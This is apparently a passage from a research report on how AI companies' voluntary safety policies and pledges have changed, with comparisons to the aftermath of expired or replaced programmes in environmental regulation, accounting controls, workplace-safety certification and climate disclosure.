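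The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It still strengthened its protections against biological risk three months later, when it released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, applied the safeguards for models with a high biological risk.

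Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, had recently dropped persuasion from its policy. But Google had also made its promises more conditional. In its February 2025 revision, it said its safeguards would be fully effective for society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its policy.

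Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, covering cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if the risk was critical and could not be reduced, and not to release one while the risk was high. These promises are stricter on paper than Anthropic's current policy. But a model reaches the thresholds only if it makes a catastrophe possible in a way that existing tools do not. A company whose models never reach them can keep its promises for years without having to stop development or hold back a release.

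### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's AI principles, written in 2018, are older than any of these policies and cover much more than severe risks. Google wrote them after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. They listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a post about the change, two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

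Google's military work grew afterwards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December, the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its staff.

Neither deal proves that Google now does something it used to refuse. Even in 2018, it said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Using Gemini to summarise contracts would not have broken the old pledge, though using it to choose targets might have. Without the list, Google no longer has to explain publicly where it draws that line, and outsiders can no longer judge new contracts against the list. Competitors that had never made Google's pledge received the same kind of award, so the general change in the market for military AI may explain the deals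 better than the list's deletion does.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frontier safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The deadline makes this pledge easier to check than most.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the results. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it counted twelve companies with a policy. Ten were among the 16 original signatories:

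| Company | First policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 |
| Naver | August 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |

The other six, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, were not on METR's list. The dates suggest that the deadline prompted some companies to publish, since six of the ten published something in the month of the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had policies before Seoul, so the pledge can't have caused those.

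METR compared the policies and found that they generally include thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection for model weights, safeguards for released models and conditions for halting work. Policies with similar headings can still differ greatly. For example, two companies may both promise to secure their weights, one against criminals and the other against foreign intelligence services. METR helped invent these policies, working on the concept with Karnofsky in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer.

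The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. Anthropic still lists its Seoul pledges, but since version 3.0 of its safety policy it has reserved the right to proceed in some circumstances without the safeguards it recommends to the industry. Whether that breaks the pledge depends on which thresholds count.

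### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies from A to F. They used 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and drew on public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities.

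OpenAI's grade had risen from a C and Google DeepMind's from a C− five months earlier, but the two sets of grades are hard to compare. The institute had changed some of the indicators and added a company, and experts can disagree about what deserves a C. The grades also depend on what companies disclose, as do scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If a company drops a promise and adds a report, as Anthropic did in version 3.0, its grade could rise or fall without any change in its safeguards.

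### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators who arrived in late 2026 can see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

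OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed area of work. They too publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A six-month delay could make some findings much less useful, such as a report that a company has stopped running a test, because the next model might already be out.

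Embedded evaluators could answer questions that the published policies leave open, such as whether Anthropic's teams still test as thoroughly as they did before version 3.0 of its safety policy. To measure the effect of the next revision, they would need to record current practice before it takes effect. For earlier revisions, they would have to rely on internal records and what employees remember. The arrangement is also voluntary, and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew it.

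## What happened to companies' practices when other voluntary programmes ended?

Factories that joined an American programme on toxic chemicals were still recycling or treating those chemicals more often than other factories up to 18 years after it ended, but any lead they had in finding ways to avoid producing the waste did not last. Almost a third of companies whose climate targets expired in 2020 never disclosed whether they had met them. Nobody has followed companies in this way after a change in AI guidance. Even in these better-documented cases, researchers disagree about how much the programmes changed companies' practices in the first place.

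### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It called the programme 33/50 after its two goals, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Companies set their own targets and chose their own methods. The EPA offered publicity and technical help, and did not penalise companies that refused to join or missed their targets. The programme expired in 1995.

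Researchers still study 33/50 because the data are unusually good. Factories must report their releases of each listed chemical every year to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. They had to do this before, during and after the programme, whether or not their company had joined. Researchers therefore have a baseline and a comparison group, and they have neither for AI guidance. However, companies supply the figures themselves and can correct them at any time.

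The programme reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early. In its final record, EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participating companies. They were only 13% of those eligible, but their factories had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The agency could check the pledges of 779 companies against the 1988 figures, and 593 of those companies had kept their pledges. The other 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990.

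Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, and non-participants by 40%. That looks like a clear success for the programme, but the EPA's totals give a different picture when they are converted into average yearly falls:

| Period | Participants | Non-participants | Participants' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–90, before the programme | 10.8% a year | 3.6% a year | 7.2 points |
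| 1990–95, mostly during it | 14.6% a year | 8.5% a year | 6.1 points |
| 1995–96, the first year after it | 10.4% | 11.0% | −0.6 points |

Participants were already cutting their releases much faster than other companies before the EPA invited anyone to join. Their lead did not grow during the programme, and it disappeared in the first year afterwards. Participants' releases kept falling at almost the same rate as before the programme, but other companies caught up.

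The EPA instead emphasised that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by nearly 11% in that first year, while releases of other chemicals in the database hardly changed. But non-participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals just as quickly, so membership of the programme can't explain the difference. These totals also depend heavily on the largest polluters, so an ordinary factory may have behaved differently.

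### Why estimates of its effect disagree

Simply comparing companies that joined with those that didn't is misleading, because companies chose whether to join. A company already planning to replace a toxic solvent could sign up, make the change and receive a certificate from the EPA. Other rules were also pushing releases down. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a preliminary draft, note that two of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer and were due to be phased out by 1996 under an international treaty. Companies also expected stricter air-pollution standards for the targeted chemicals from 2000.

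In the first major estimate, Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participation reduced releases in the chemical industry. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappeared once they allowed for cuts made before the programme and for changes that affected all companies in the same year. But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also allowed for yearly changes and found that participation had cut releases by more than 45% of the participants' 1990 level.

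Estimates also depend on who counts as a participant. The EPA listed a whole company as a member even if only one of its factories took part. In Bi and Khanna's draft, the participating companies owned 5,832 factories, but only 1,033 of them had joined. Counting all 5,832 as participants mixes the factories that joined with nearly five times as many that did not, which can hide a real effect. In their published paper, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) reported that releases fell significantly faster at participating factories, and that the effect looked weaker when they used company membership instead.

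But Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also had data on individual factories and found no effect. They looked only at companies that had joined, and compared factories that made their own commitment with factories that did not. Suppose a head office joins the programme and orders two factories to cut releases by 30%, but only one sends the EPA a commitment. If both factories make the cut, this comparison would show no effect even if the programme had caused the whole reduction. Bi and Khanna avoided this problem by including factories whose owners had never joined, but those owners may have differed from participants, for example by having managers who cared less about pollution.

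| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon, 1999 | Chemical industry, 1989–93 | Companies that did not join | A cut of less than 19% | May include earlier cuts and general trends |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies in more industries, 1991–95 | Companies that did not join | None | Counts whole companies as participants |
| Innes and Sam, 2008 | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | Invited companies that did not join | A cut of more than 45% | Counts whole companies, and only those with published financial data |
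| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 factories of 197 participating companies, 1991–95 | Factories of participating companies that made no commitment of their own | None | The comparison factories may have made cuts for the programme too |
| Bi and Khanna, 2012 | Factories (12,463 in the draft), 1988–95 | Factories that did not join | A significantly faster fall | Relies on statistical corrections for which factories chose to join |

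Innes and Sam suggest that companies may also have joined to face fewer inspections. The EPA said participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model. If companies were cutting pollution to keep inspectors away, they had less reason to continue once the EPA stopped keeping a list of participants. They also estimate that at least 70% of the programme's effect came in its first year, so companies had several years to get used to the change before the programme ended.

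### What remained after 1995

Much less research covers the years after the programme, and some reported findings are hard to trace. In a 2008 draft, Bi and Khanna wrote that a forthcoming article by Sam and Innes had found significant reductions in 1996–98, but Sam and Innes's published article stops at 1995. Later authors credit Bi and Khanna with finding that the programme had no effect on emissions in the years just after 1995, but Bi and Khanna's published article covers 1988 to 1995, according to its abstract.

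The longest follow-up of emissions is a conference paper. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, used data on about 20,000 factories up to 2013. They measured how far each factory's emissions had moved from their 1988–90 level, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals, and then compared the two groups:

**estimated effect = change at participating factories − change at other factories over the same years**

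Their calculation uses logarithms of emissions, and they read the results directly as percentages. This overstates large effects. A result of −0.935, which they describe as a reduction of more than 90%, is really a reduction of about 61%. These are the converted figures for the targeted chemicals:

| Period | Main model | Model based on early invitations |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–95 | 22% lower | 49% lower |
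| 1996–2004 | 28% lower | 61% lower |
| 2005–13 | 24% lower | 59% lower |

In the main model, participating factories' lead over the others stayed about the same for 18 years after the programme ended, and the small differences between the three periods could be due to chance. Hoang and colleagues report an "additional 20-30%" reduction after 1995 in their abstract, but every figure in the table is measured from 1988–90 and so includes changes made before the programme ended.

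The second model is meant to remove the effect of self-selection. It uses the EPA's first invitations, which went to about 600 companies and made their factories more likely to join. This works only if an early invitation had no other connection with later emissions. Hoang and colleagues say the EPA picked those companies from a *Fortune* magazine ranking, not because of their emissions. But according to the EPA's final record, they were the companies with the largest releases, and the same three researchers later said so too. Large polluters may have had more to cut and faced more scrutiny, so these higher estimates are hard to trust.

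A third model produced much smaller figures, between 5% and 11%, and the one for 2005–13 could be due to chance. The model failed a statistical check, and Hoang and colleagues warn that it may be biased. Its figures also measure something different, closer to extra cuts per year than to a total gap, because the model takes account of each factory's emissions in the previous year.

One weakness of the main model is its assumption that the two groups would have followed the same path without the programme. Hoang and colleagues' charts support this for the average factory before 1991, but the EPA's totals show participants improving faster than non-participants well before then. Another weakness is that the sample changed over time. The average factory appears in fewer than nine of the 26 years, so the 2013 results come partly from different factories than the 1991 results. If the dirtiest participating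 factories closed or moved abroad, participants would look cleaner on average even if the remaining factories had changed nothing.

### Which practices lasted

Emissions show whether the pollution came back, but not what the factories did to keep it down. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied the practices of about 12,000 factories. They separated ways of producing less waste, such as replacing a solvent, from three ways of dealing with existing waste: recycling a chemical, burning it for energy, or treating it so that it is destroyed or made safer.

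The EPA had hoped to encourage prevention and ranked treatment last. This table shows how much more likely participation made a factory to report each practice for the targeted chemicals:

| Practice | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prevention measures | +9 points | −5 points | No clear difference |
| Recycling | +13 points | +8 points | +20 points |
| Burning for energy | +10 points | No clear difference | No clear difference |
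| Treatment | +35 points | +31 points | +24 points |

About two-thirds of the effect on treatment remained in the last period, but the effect on new prevention measures disappeared as soon as the programme ended. Treatment and recycling also remained more common for chemicals that the programme had never targeted, so the factories had apparently applied what they learned more widely.

The lost lead in prevention does not mean that factories dropped their old measures, because they report a measure only when they introduce it. McGuire and colleagues describe how the manufacturer Eaton set out to replace a chlorinated solvent that it used to clean metal parts. Once a factory has switched solvents, it has nothing new to report the following year, even if it never uses the old one again. By contrast, factories report every year how much waste they treat. The table therefore shows that factories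 kept treating waste and that participants no longer introduced new prevention measures faster than other factories did. It can't show how many of the earlier measures were still in place.

The conference paper found a similar decline. In its main model, participating factories introduced an average of 0.6 more prevention measures than other factories during the programme and 0.1 more in the following nine years. After that, there was no difference. Hoang and colleagues also cite a study of patents that found participants' environmental inventions rose during the programme and fell after 1995.

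The research on practices has no baseline, which is its greatest weakness. The EPA did not report these practices before 1991, so McGuire and colleagues can't rule out that participants already treated more of their waste than others did. They tried to correct for this by using the early invitations again, this time allowing for how much each parent company had emitted in 1990. The yes-or-no measure also doesn't show whether a practice was scaled back, so a factory that cut its recycling by 90% would still count as having kept the practice.

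### Performance Track

Performance Track illustrates the need for caution about programmes with weaker evidence. The EPA started it during the Clinton administration for companies with excellent environmental records, and closed it in 2009. Members got publicity, and Innes and Sam also list less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits among the benefits.

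EPA officials repeatedly said that Performance Track attracted top environmental performers and led them to make large gains. In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) concluded that members could not be shown to be top performers. Members differed most from non-members in how readily they engaged with government and community groups. In a shorter account for The Regulatory Review, *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, Coglianese and Nash wrote that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success".

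Some members may have made real improvements that the available data did not reveal. But without a known effect in 2008, nobody could tell from a member's emissions in 2010 whether that effect had persisted. For example, a factory that emitted 100 tonnes a year before joining, as a member and after the closure would have kept its practices, but not because of the programme.

The finding about outreach also matters for AI pledges. Companies that are good at working with governments may be more likely to sign a pledge and to describe their efforts well. Researchers could then mistake good public relations for better safety practice, both before and after the pledge ends.

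### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies can also drop a promise by no longer mentioning it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced what happened to 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. It used data from CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental information from companies.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
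|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

The companies in the last row announced a target and then did not disclose the result. Each target expired on a date the company had chosen, so it was clear when the company should have reported. Nobody had withdrawn the targets or changed the rules.

Leaving out the companies that disclosed no result makes the results look much better, because only 12% of the rest missed their target. The researchers could estimate the outcome for 117 of the disappeared targets, all of them for total emissions. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), 63% of these companies would have missed. If the other 203 disappeared targets were missed at the same rate, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their targets. This estimate is rough because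 the other targets may have been easier or harder to reach.

Still, more than a third of the 117 would have met their targets. When a company stops reporting, that may be a sign of failure, but it doesn't prove that the company stopped trying. The person responsible may have left, or the company may have merged with another or set a new target for 2030.

The press covered only three of the 88 companies that openly missed their emissions targets. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, no significant harm to the companies' environmental scores or the tone of their press coverage, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, the researchers could have missed a small reaction, but they should have seen a large one.

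The press was also more likely to report a result when the company had disclosed it. A company that misses its target therefore has a reason to say nothing, since silence carries almost no risk of bad publicity and admitting the miss carries at least a small one. Outsiders can't easily expose the silent companies, because the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared.

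The study's main limitation is that it covers only companies that had set targets, so it can't show how much of the 633 companies' success came from having a target and how much came from cheaper renewable power or, in 2020, the pandemic. It also provides little evidence about what companies did in 2021. A company could meet its target on time and let its emissions rise again the next year.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

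Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The largest American banks left around the start of 2025, and that October the remaining members voted to close the alliance. It left its guidance on setting targets available, so banks could keep following it after the alliance closed.

The best research on what membership changed predates the closure. The economists Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez used loan records from 19 European countries to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks did not cut lending to high-emission industries more than the others did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. The data cover only a few years, and banks might need longer to change their lending because many loans run for years.

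These results make the alliance's closure a poor test of whether practices persist. If membership had not changed a bank's lending, steady lending after the closure would not show lasting commitment. Practices inside the banks, such as measuring borrowers' emissions, might be a better test, because a bank could cut the team that does this work and its total lending might look the same.

### A legal duty with weaker enforcement

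American rules on conflict minerals differ from voluntary programmes because the legal duty stayed in force while its enforcement weakened. A 2010 law requires listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as the tin in a circuit board, come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or neighbouring countries. A company that has reason to think they do must investigate its supply chain in more detail and publish a report. In April 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the more detailed investigation.

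The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews a sample of the companies' reports every year. It found the 2017 and 2018 reports broadly similar to earlier ones. The number of companies filing was slowly falling, but it had been before 2017 too.

The 2017 reports are weak evidence that companies carried on when they could have done less, because the reports were due by the end of May and companies had probably done most of the work before the April announcement. The 2018 reports are better evidence. But the law still existed, and a later administration could have started enforcing it again. Customers with their own rules on minerals would also have kept asking for the information. Companies that kept investigating might still have stopped if Congress had repealed the law.

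### What carries over to AI

The warning about silence applies most directly to AI. Stopping reporting takes no more effort for an AI company than for a cement company, which is none. Most signatories of the AI Elections Accord, for example, did not answer the Brennan Center's final questions. Researchers who study an expired AI pledge should count the silent companies separately, as Jiang and colleagues did, and look for other evidence about them.

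The results of 33/50 are harder to apply to AI because the research depended on a law that made every large factory report its releases, including factories that had ignored the programme. No equivalent law exists for most AI practices. A company does not have to tell anyone how many of its systems it tested for bias this year, whether or not it adopted the guidance. Even the Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on voluntary disclosure.

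Factories' emissions could also be measured in pounds by weight, whereas there is no agreed unit for the harm that an AI review board prevents. Even with good emissions data, researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether 33/50 worked, so evidence from a handful of developers' websites is unlikely to settle the same question for AI. The statistical methods would also be harder to apply to so few companies. McGuire and colleagues studied about 12,000 factories, whereas the White House commitments had 16 signatories.

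The contrast between treatment and prevention suggests which AI practices to check first. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is like treatment equipment in that it keeps running once a company has built it into a product. Designing a new bias test for each model is more like looking for new ways to prevent waste, because someone has to start again every time. If AI companies behave like the factories, they will keep using the filters longer than they keep designing new tests. The analogy may not hold, because developers replace products much faster than factories replace equipment.

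Companies also had more time to build habits under 33/50 than under the AI guidance. A factory that joined in 1991 had about four years to install equipment and train staff before the programme expired. Australia's voluntary AI standard lasted 13 months, and the US Labor Department's guide on AI at work lasted three months.

Public attention may matter as well. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* describes research in which the largest polluters were more committed to cutting pollution under voluntary programmes because the public was watching them more closely. Journalists and campaigners compare each version of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, but if a furniture shop that uses AI to sort job applications stops checking the results for bias, probably only its own staff will notice.

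## What happened when a new standard replaced an old one in other fields?

Most companies moved to the new standard within a year or two if outside auditors checked their work, but many of the others took much longer. Among American listed companies with audited financial controls, 82% cited the new version of a leading accounting framework in the first year after the old one was superseded, and 99% did two years later. Among companies that assessed their own controls, only 70% cited it after three years. These figures measure which version companies cited, which is weaker evidence of what their staff did.

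### The COSO framework

American law requires listed companies to assess their *internal controls* over financial reporting every year. A typical control is a rule that two people must approve any large payment. Companies must base the assessment on a "suitable" framework, but they can choose which one. The most common choice was a framework published in 1992 by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. COSO is not a regulator and has no enforcement power, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so using its framework was voluntary.

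COSO published a new version of its internal control framework in May 2013. The new version kept the five components of the old one, such as risk assessment and monitoring, and spelled out 17 principles under them. Companies could use either version until 15 December 2014, when COSO would consider the old one superseded. COSO also asked companies to state which version they were using.

Because companies name their framework in their annual reports, researchers could count who had moved. The research firm Audit Analytics did so in *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework* and three yearly updates:

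| Fiscal year | Companies with audited controls citing the 2013 version | Companies with only a management assessment citing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 82% | 37% |
| 2015 | 96% | 51% |
| 2016 | 99% | 63% |
| 2017 | Over 99% | 70% |

The 2016 update gives 82% as the previous year's figure for audited companies, but that is the 2014 figure. The 2015 update reported 96%.

Not all the companies missing from the last column were using the 1992 version. For 2014, more than 40% of the companies without an audit named no version, so fewer than 23% could have cited the 1992 one. At least 15 companies cited the 1992 version for 2014 and then named none for 2015. They may have moved to the new version and no longer thought the version worth mentioning, or kept the old one and preferred not to say so.

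### What the regulator said

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never set a deadline for companies to stop using the 1992 COSO framework. In September 2013, its staff said that the longer a company used that version, the more likely it was to receive questions about whether the version was still suitable (Center for Audit Quality, *SEC Regulations Committee September 25, 2013*, 2013). A week before the transition period ended, an SEC official still expected no questions about that year's reports, but did expect comments later (Orenstein, in *AICPA, SEC Discuss COSO Transition*).

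By the time Audit Analytics reviewed the 2015 reports, more than 65 companies, some of them very large, had received comment letters. The letter that Audit Analytics quotes contained a request to state in future which version the company had used. A company could comply by adding a date to one sentence, without changing any controls.

Park, Qin and colleagues found that companies that stayed with the old version of the COSO framework faced more regulatory scrutiny, and investors seemed to find those companies' earnings announcements less credible (*Determinants and consequences of noncompliance with the 2013 COSO framework*, 2021).

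### Who kept the old version

Auditing explains only part of the gap between the two columns in the table, because companies that need an audit of their controls are generally larger and have more staff to do the paperwork. Comparing audited companies with each other is a better test of the auditors' influence. A working paper, *Does Prompt Compliance with the COSO 2013 Framework Signal a Commitment*, did this for 3,911 companies outside the financial sector and found that 347 of them (9%) still used the 1992 version after the transition period.

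Those 347 tended to be smaller and to have more lines of business. They were also more likely to have disclosed a *material weakness*, a flaw serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Clients of the accounting firm KPMG were less likely to have switched, even after the researchers allowed for size and other differences. A member of COSO's board had told the researchers that KPMG did not encourage clients to switch early.

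A partner at PwC gave different advice, saying the firm strongly recommended the new version but would respect a client's sound business reasons for waiting. Chuck Landes, who sat on COSO's board and worked for the American accountants' professional body, told auditors that a client who was "just blowing off" the move was showing a poor attitude to control in general, and that they should consider this in their assessment. An auditor who took this advice could make it harder for a client to keep the old version, although no rule prohibited it.

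### Did the controls change too?

For many companies, moving to COSO 2013 was largely relabelling. The consulting firm Protiviti reports in *Top 10 Lessons Learned From Implementing COSO 2013* that most companies simply matched their existing controls to the 17 principles, which took 80 to 300 hours. Each company made its own crosswalk. Many found gaps, often because they had never counted a suitable control they already had. For example, a company might have checked the backgrounds of its finance staff for years but only now listed the checks as evidence for a principle.

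*A survey on firms' implementation of COSO's 2013 Internal Control–Integrated Framework* (Lawson, Muriel and Sanders, 2017) asked accounting professionals, mainly at large listed companies, about the effects of the new framework. Most reported a change to controls in at least one of the framework's five components. But their companies generally had effective controls already, which limited both the costs and the benefits. The survey is useful support for Protiviti's account, because Protiviti sells help with such transitions.

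Citing the new version did not by itself fix weak controls. Another 250 companies moved to it between 2016 and 2017, and 162 of them reported ineffective controls in 2017. According to Audit Analytics, 148 of those 162 had also reported ineffective controls the year before, under the old version. In 2014, an SEC official had said it would be surprising if a company found a material weakness under the new version that had not existed under the old one.

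There is some evidence of longer-term benefits. *The Adoption and Consequences of COSO 2013* found that late adopters were less likely to report weaknesses in their computer-related controls once they used the new version. *Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework* (Udeh, 2020) found that companies that switched on time still had fewer material weaknesses than late adopters, but slightly more than before they switched. The increase may mean that the controls got worse or that auditors looked harder. Companies that switched on time already had better controls, so their lead over late adopters is weak evidence about the new version's effect.

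### Certificates for workplace safety

With management-system standards, outside auditors influence which text a company uses and also certify that it complies. A company hires a certification body to inspect how it manages, say, workplace safety, and receives a certificate if it passes. For years the main safety standard was OHSAS 18001, written by a group of standards and certification organisations. In March 2018, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a replacement, ISO 45001.

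The rules for moving were strict. Under IAF's *Requirements for the Migration to ISO 45001:2018 from OHSAS 18001:2007* (2018), issued by the international association of accreditation bodies, companies had three years to switch. Any certificate to the old standard issued during that time had to expire at the end of it. The steps were roughly these:

1. The company compared its existing system with the new standard and planned how to fill the gaps.
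2. The auditor examined the changes, often during a routine visit extended by at least one working day.
3. The company corrected any serious failings, and the auditor verified the corrections.
4. For minor failings, the auditor had to accept a plan for correcting them.
5. The certification body issued the new certificate.

The pandemic pushed the deadline for moving to ISO 45001 from March 2021 to 30 September 2021, according to *Extension of Migration Period for ISO 45001* (2020), from Britain's accreditation body. Certificates to the old standard could stay valid longer in countries whose laws still referred to it.

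The clearest figures come from Italy, where Accredia (2018), the national accreditation body, counted almost 17,000 companies certified to the old standard in early 2018. According to slides that cite Accredia's database, 87% of certifications had moved to the new standard by July 2021, and 95% had by November, two months after the deadline. More than 5% of companies may have dropped out, because a company that gave up its certificate in 2019, for example, may already have disappeared from the database. Still, 95% is high for a change that required every company to pass another audit.

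### Why worldwide counts are misleading

Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the whole world from the ISO Survey, the yearly count of certificates. OHSAS 18001 was not an ISO standard, so the survey has no baseline for it. The survey does show how many companies held the new certificate, including companies that had never held the old one. In the table below, ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, serves as a comparison because its 2015 edition stayed in place throughout:

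| Year | ISO 45001 certificates | ISO 9001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,952 | 878,664 |
| 2019 | 38,654 | 883,521 |
| 2020 | 190,481 | 916,842 |
| 2022 | 397,339 | 1,265,216 |
| 2023 | 185,166 | 837,978 |
| 2024 | 542,527 | 1,474,118 |

The figures up to 2020 come from the Chartered Quality Institute's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*, those for 2022 from ISO's table, and those for the last two years from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

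The jump in 2020 fits the transition, since companies were approaching what had been the final deadline. The 53% fall in safety certificates in 2023 does not fit it, because ISO 9001 certificates also fell by 34% that year without a new edition, and both then rose to record levels. It is far more likely that certification bodies stopped reporting than that hundreds of thousands of companies gave up their certificates and got them back. ISO (2021) had warned that these bodies take part voluntarily and that their participation varies from year to year.

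The method changed again for 2024, when ISO switched from voluntary submissions to a central database, according to the security company Bright Defense in *ISO 27001* (2026). But some German certificates may be missing from the database because Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certification bodies to upload their data, as it explains in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*.

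The number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by 47,433 in 2017, while companies were moving from the 2008 edition to the 2015 one, but the way certificates were counted also changed during this transition. Woods notes in *The value of ISO certification* that earlier surveys had often counted every site covered by a certificate, and that correcting this removed 52,497 from Italy's total alone. Outside Italy, the number rose by about 5,000. Some companies may still have used the deadline to give up certification, since Woods also notes that certificates had declined at the end of two earlier ISO 9001 transitions.

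The survey counted 96,709 certificates in 2024 for ISO 27001, the information security standard. That total combines the 2013 and 2022 editions, so it doesn't show how many companies had moved to the 2022 edition.

### When a company gives up its certificate

A company may keep up a practice after giving up its certificate. A small manufacturer might decide the auditor's fee is no longer worth paying but continue its monthly safety inspections because they prevent injuries. Another might continue them for a year, then inspect less often because nobody outside the company asks for the records. The next ISO Survey would omit both companies because it counts certificates, so it could not show which one had kept up its inspections.

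Accident records would be a better guide to the outcome. Accredia reports that, in data from 2017 to 2021, accidents were 22.6% less frequent in companies with certified safety systems. That period covers most of the move to ISO 45001, so certified companies as a group still had a better record while they were changing standards. But safer companies may be more likely to seek certification, and the comparison doesn't follow companies whose certificates ended. Researchers would need to inspect the same workplaces before and after certification ended to find out what those companies kept doing.

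### Climate disclosures

In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended that companies publish 11 kinds of information, such as how the board oversees climate risks. In June 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued a climate standard, IFRS S2, that incorporated all 11 and required more detail. The task force disbanded that October, and the IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent body, took over monitoring companies' disclosures.

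The foundation also published a comparison of the two texts. A company that meets the new standard meets the old recommendations, but the reverse is not true. Companies could keep using the old recommendations if no law required the new standard.

In its final status report, the task force found that 58% of the companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 disclosures for 2022, and 4% had made all 11. The IFRS Foundation's first report, in November 2024, put the share making all 11 at 2–3% for 2023. The two reports covered different sets of companies, so the lower figure may only reflect the sample. Companies were also writing their 2023 reports only a few months after the task force disbanded, which was early to look for a decline. For some companies, the disclosures weren't purely voluntary. Britain, for example, had already told its largest listed companies to make them or explain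 why they hadn't.

### The three replacements compared

| | COSO 1992 to 2013 | OHSAS 18001 to ISO 45001 | TCFD to ISSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 15 December 2014, after 19 months | September 2021, after three and a half years | Task force disbanded October 2023; no deadline for companies |
| Crosswalk | Same five components; companies matched their own controls to the 17 principles | Companies and auditors identified the gaps | Published comparison; new standard includes the old recommendations |
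| Outside auditor | For larger companies | For every certificate | Not required by the recommendations |
| Regulator's interest | SEC asked companies to name the version | Some national laws cited the old standard | Some countries required disclosure |
| Observed result | 99% of audited companies and 63% of the others cited the new version for 2016 | 95% of Italian certifications had moved by November 2021 | No reliable before-and-after rate |

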